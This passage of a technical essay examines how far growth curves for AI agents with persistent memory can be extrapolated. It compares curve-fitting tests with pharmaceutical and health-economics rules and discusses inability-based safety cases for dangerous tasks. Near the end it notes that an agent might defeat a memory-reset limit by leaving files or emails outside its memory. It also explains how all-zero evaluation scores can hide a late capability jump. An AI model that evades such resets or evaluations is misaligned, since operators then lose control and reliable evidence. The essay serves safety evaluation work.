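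In the running example, the only useful cut-off is 40 tasks. Fitted to the first four checkpoints, the exponential forecasts 53 percent at task 80, the hyperbola 56 and the logarithm 59. The observed score is 56 percent with a standard error of at least 3.5 points, so all three forecasts are within one standard error of it. But the curves differ by 20 points at task 400. An accurate forecast at twice the cut-off therefore gives some support to a claim about 160 tasks and very little to a claim about 400.

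The ratio only partly measures difficulty, because forecasting from task 40 to task 80 is easy if the agent's performance has already levelled off and hard if the agent is about to start using a new tool. Forecasts from different cut-offs also share most of their data, so five accurate forecasts from one set of lineages are much weaker evidence than five from separate studies. The evaluator should still report the errors for every curve on the list, including those that failed, because picking the best curve afterwards makes it look more reliable than it is.

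### When the fitted parameters move

A related test asks whether a curve's parameters stay the same as more data come in. An evaluator who gets a ceiling of 60 percent from five checkpoints and 75 percent from six has little reason to expect that the seventh will leave it at 75. Rosel and colleagues adapted this idea from econometrics for latent growth curves, which are growth curves with random effects for each person, and call it a *parameter constancy test*. It has four steps:

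1. Fit the curve to all the measurement occasions.
2. Drop the last occasion, or the last few, and fit the curve again.
3. Return to the full data, fix the average curve at the values from step 2, and estimate only the remaining parameters, such as the differences between people.
4. Compare the fits from steps 1 and 3 with a chi-squared test. If fixing the curve makes the fit clearly worse, the parameters weren't constant.

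In the air traffic control data, the exponential curve passed with the last one or two of the six trials dropped ($p = 0.96$ and $p = 0.78$) and failed with three dropped ($p < 0.001$). It therefore passed when extrapolated to 1.5 times the number of trials kept (6/4) and failed at twice that number (6/3). A quadratic curve, which psychologists often use for such data, failed with one trial dropped. It peaks halfway between the fifth and sixth trials and then falls, although people's scores were still rising.

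A good fit did not indicate constancy. The exponential fitted the first three trials better than all six (0.991 against 0.946 on the usual index, where 1 is perfect), but the curve from those three trials failed the test. Almost any curve with three parameters can match the averages from only three trials.

The choice of curve affects the ceiling. Rosel and colleagues also fitted a power curve, which is nearly identical to the exponential over the six trials.

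| Trials used | Ceiling, exponential | Ceiling, power curve |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 35.3 | 58.4 |
| 5 | 35.0 | 66.0 |
| 4 | 36.1 | 183.3 |

The Akaike criterion clearly favours the exponential, by 13 points. But the power curve passed the constancy test with one trial dropped ($p = 0.71$), even though its ceiling moved by almost 8 points. The test covers the whole curve over the six trials, which can stay almost the same when the ceiling changes a lot. An evaluator who cares about the ceiling should therefore run the test and also list the ceiling at every cut-off, as in the table.

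Step 3 of the test treats the values from the shortened data as exact, so in a study with many agent lineages the test can reject a curve whose parameters moved only by chance. With four lineages the opposite error is more likely, because the test has too little data to detect a real change in the parameters and will pass almost any curve.

### What has to stay the same

No test on past data can account for a change in the system itself. A claim about 400 tasks assumes that four conditions hold between task 80 and task 400.

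A claim about a horizon longer than any tested run requires the mix of tasks to stay the same. If an assistant that handled refunds begins handling contracts, its notes cover less of its work, and its score may drop and then climb along a new curve. An evaluator can record the share of each kind of task during the test and compare it with the shares in the deployment logs every month.

The memory system has to stay the same too, including its size limits and the software around it. A setting unrelated to the notes can also affect scores. On 42 EdgeBench tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 5.8 points higher after two hours, and 4.4 points higher after twelve, with a context limit of a million tokens than with a limit of 200,000. Its workspace files were available in both cases. The difference is larger than its average gain over the last six hours of the main experiment.

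Extending a growth curve beyond the tested run assumes that the model stays the same, which is hard to guarantee over a long deployment because providers replace models often. EdgeBench measured how many points agents gained in their first two hours on 18 tasks where the models started at similar levels. The gain was about eight times as large for GPT-5.5 (April 2026) as for GPT-5-Codex (September 2025). A curve fitted to one model is therefore a poor guide to its successor, and if a claim covers half a year of use, the model may be replaced before that period ends.

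Finally, extrapolation assumes that the agent won't cross a threshold that the test never reached. Suppose its notes grow by 500 tokens per task and it reads all of them before each task. They take up 40,000 tokens at task 80 and fill a 200,000-token context window at task 400. What happens next depends on how the software shortens or drops old notes, and the five checkpoints provide no evidence about this. Spencer's memory systems swapped ranks when a size limit that had hardly mattered after three weeks began to push out old facts.

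An evaluator can often test a threshold without a long run. They can pad the memory of a copy of the agent to 200,000 tokens with notes from other lineages, or lower the limit to 40,000, and see whether the score collapses when the space runs out. These tests don't measure what the agent would have learned by task 400, but they can rule out one way for the forecast to fail.

### Limits on extrapolation in other fields

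Drug makers face a similar problem when they want to sell a tablet with a two-year shelf life after storing it for only one year. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together regulators and drug companies, set out the rules in its Q1E guideline. The company fits a regression line to measurements such as the amount of active ingredient, and the shelf life ends where the confidence limit around the line crosses the acceptable level.

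Q1E also capped how far beyond the data a company could extend a shelf-life claim. For a product stored at room temperature that held up in tests at higher heat and humidity, the shelf life could be up to twice the period of the long-term data, but no more than 12 months beyond it. If the product changed significantly under the harsher conditions but not under intermediate ones, the limits fell to one and a half times and 6 months. The company had to confirm the claim with continued testing. *Which GMP Requirements Apply to Stability Studies in the Pharmaceutical Industry?* notes that Q1E also covered when to pool several batches. If the batches differed too much, the one with the shortest life set the shelf life for all, which is much more cautious than averaging over lineages.

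The figures above come from Q1E, and the current limits may differ. According to EMA's *ICH Q1 guideline on stability testing of drug substances and drug products*, the new Q1 replaces Q1A to Q1F. RAPS's *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing* reports that the final version changed several things in the April 2025 draft. The draft still allowed extrapolation. In RAPS's *Convergence*, a speaker calls a long-term study that runs until the product reaches its limit the "easiest way" to set a shelf life, with modelling or limited extrapolation as options when data are scarce.

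Health economists can't use such a cap, because a cancer drug's value depends on how long patients live, often decades after a three-year trial. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises on which treatments the health service in England should pay for. In its guidance on survival analysis, NICE asks companies to fit several standard curves and compare them by fit and by whether their long-term predictions are plausible given other data and clinicians' views. In its methods manual, it also asks for alternative scenarios, for example that the drug's benefit lasts, fades, or stops when the trial does. This is the envelope approach, with outside evidence used to narrow the range of predictions.

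| Setting | Largest extrapolation ratio | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Drug stability under Q1E | 2, and at most 12 months beyond the data | Little change in harsher storage tests |
| Survival extrapolation for NICE | No fixed limit | Several curves, outside data, stated scenarios |
| Saturation rule of Singh and colleagues | 3, measured in cost | The fitted curve reaches 90 percent of its rise |
| *EdgeBench* forecast | 1.85 tested | Averages over 134 tasks |

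The ratio of 2 works for drugs for reasons that don't apply to agents. A sealed tablet usually breaks down gradually, and heating it for a few months can show how the breakdown will proceed. No known stress test speeds up learning from experience as reliably. Agents with persistent memory also lack the decades of long-term records that make NICE's plausibility checks possible. Until such records exist, it is better not to assume that extrapolating to a ratio of 2 is safe, and to require strong reasons for going further.

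### Inability claims when the score is zero

These limits matter most for safety cases based on inability, the argument that a system is safe because it can't do the dangerous thing. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues published a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking skills. The template breaks the main claim down into ways harm could happen, proxy tasks for each, the settings in which evaluators test those tasks, and the results.

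The tested settings should include accumulated memory, since a test that starts with an empty memory folder covers only the agent's first day. The external reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming safety case raised a similar concern, and developers who rely on METR's time horizons as evidence need to fill the same gap.

Adding checkpoints gives limited support to an inability argument because the scores are often all zero. Suppose that at each of five checkpoints, four lineages make a total of 200 attempts at a dangerous task and never succeed. If the attempts are independent, the evaluator can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the success rate at task 80 is below about 1.5 percent. A curve fitted to the five zeros is flat, with a ceiling of zero.

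But a log-sigmoid curve with a ceiling of 50 percent, a midpoint at 400 tasks and a steepness of 4 fits the zeros almost as well.

| Experience (tasks) | Expected success rate |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0.005% |
| 80 | 0.08% |
| 400 | 25% |
| 800 | 47% |

An agent on this curve would have about an 84 percent chance of failing all 1,000 attempts, and would then succeed on a quarter of its attempts at task 400. A rise this late and this steep may be uncommon, but the zeros alone can't rule it out. It could happen if the agent spent hundreds of tasks collecting parts of a tool that only works when complete.

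The best remedy is to give partial credit for each step of the task. On a ten-step task, an evaluator who records the steps would see an agent's success rate per step rise from 50 to 60 percent while its pass rate on the whole task was still below 1 percent. If the step scores are also flat and low, the claim that the agent can't do the task has much better support.

### Three claims from the same data

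Suppose the invented scores came from a dangerous task, and the developer has to act if the average reaches 80 percent. The evaluator could limit the claim to the tested horizon, include a stated margin, or base the claim on a fitted asymptote.

The claim limited to the tested horizon is that the average score stays below 80 percent for the first 80 tasks. The observed score is 56 percent, and adding the widest margin calculated earlier, 21 points, brings it to 77. The best argument for this claim is that it needs no growth curve, and an operator can enforce the 80-task limit by restoring the memory to an earlier copy whenever a lineage reaches it. The best argument against it is that operators want agents that keep learning, so there will be pressure to relax a limit that discards their experience. Restoring the memory can also fail to enforce the limit, because an agent may have left files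 or emails outside its memory, or someone may merge the notes of several lineages into a single memory that draws on far more than 80 tasks.

An evaluator can make this claim more useful by keeping a few test lineages ahead of the deployed ones. If the test lineages reach 160 tasks before any deployed agent reaches 80, the deployed agents operate at a ratio of one half, and the evaluator sees a late jump before the users do. This costs more because the test lineages have to do similar work faster than the deployed agents.

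A claim with a stated margin can extend further, for example to 160 tasks, which is twice the longest tested run. The three curves give 55, 60 and 64 percent there, and the highest upper limit among them is about 76 percent, 4 points below the threshold. Allowing for differences between lineages would use up that margin, so an evaluator with four lineages couldn't make this claim. At 400 tasks the upper limit is 94 percent, and the claim fails for any number of lineages unless longer runs rule out the logarithmic curve. A margin is useful mainly because it puts a number on the uncertainty, which the next checkpoint can show to be wrong. Its main weakness is that it covers only gradual growth along the listed curves. A sudden new skill can cross any margin, and there are too few long records of agents with memory to know how often that happens.

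A claim based on a fitted asymptote covers runs of any length. An evaluator who fits the exponential can report that the score levels off at 55 percent, 25 points below the threshold. The hyperbola levels off 15 points below it, and the logarithm reaches 80 percent after about 640 tasks. The choice of formula therefore determines whether the evaluator concludes that the agent is safe. The EdgeBench paper warns that its fitted ceiling isn't necessarily an absolute bound.

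An asymptote is more convincing when the evaluator has evidence for it besides the fitted curve. The tests described earlier, which give saved copies of the agent expert notes or extra storage, can provide that evidence by showing that the model or the memory limit sets the ceiling. The claim then depends mostly on the experiment. It holds only for that model and memory limit, so the operator has to test it again after every upgrade.
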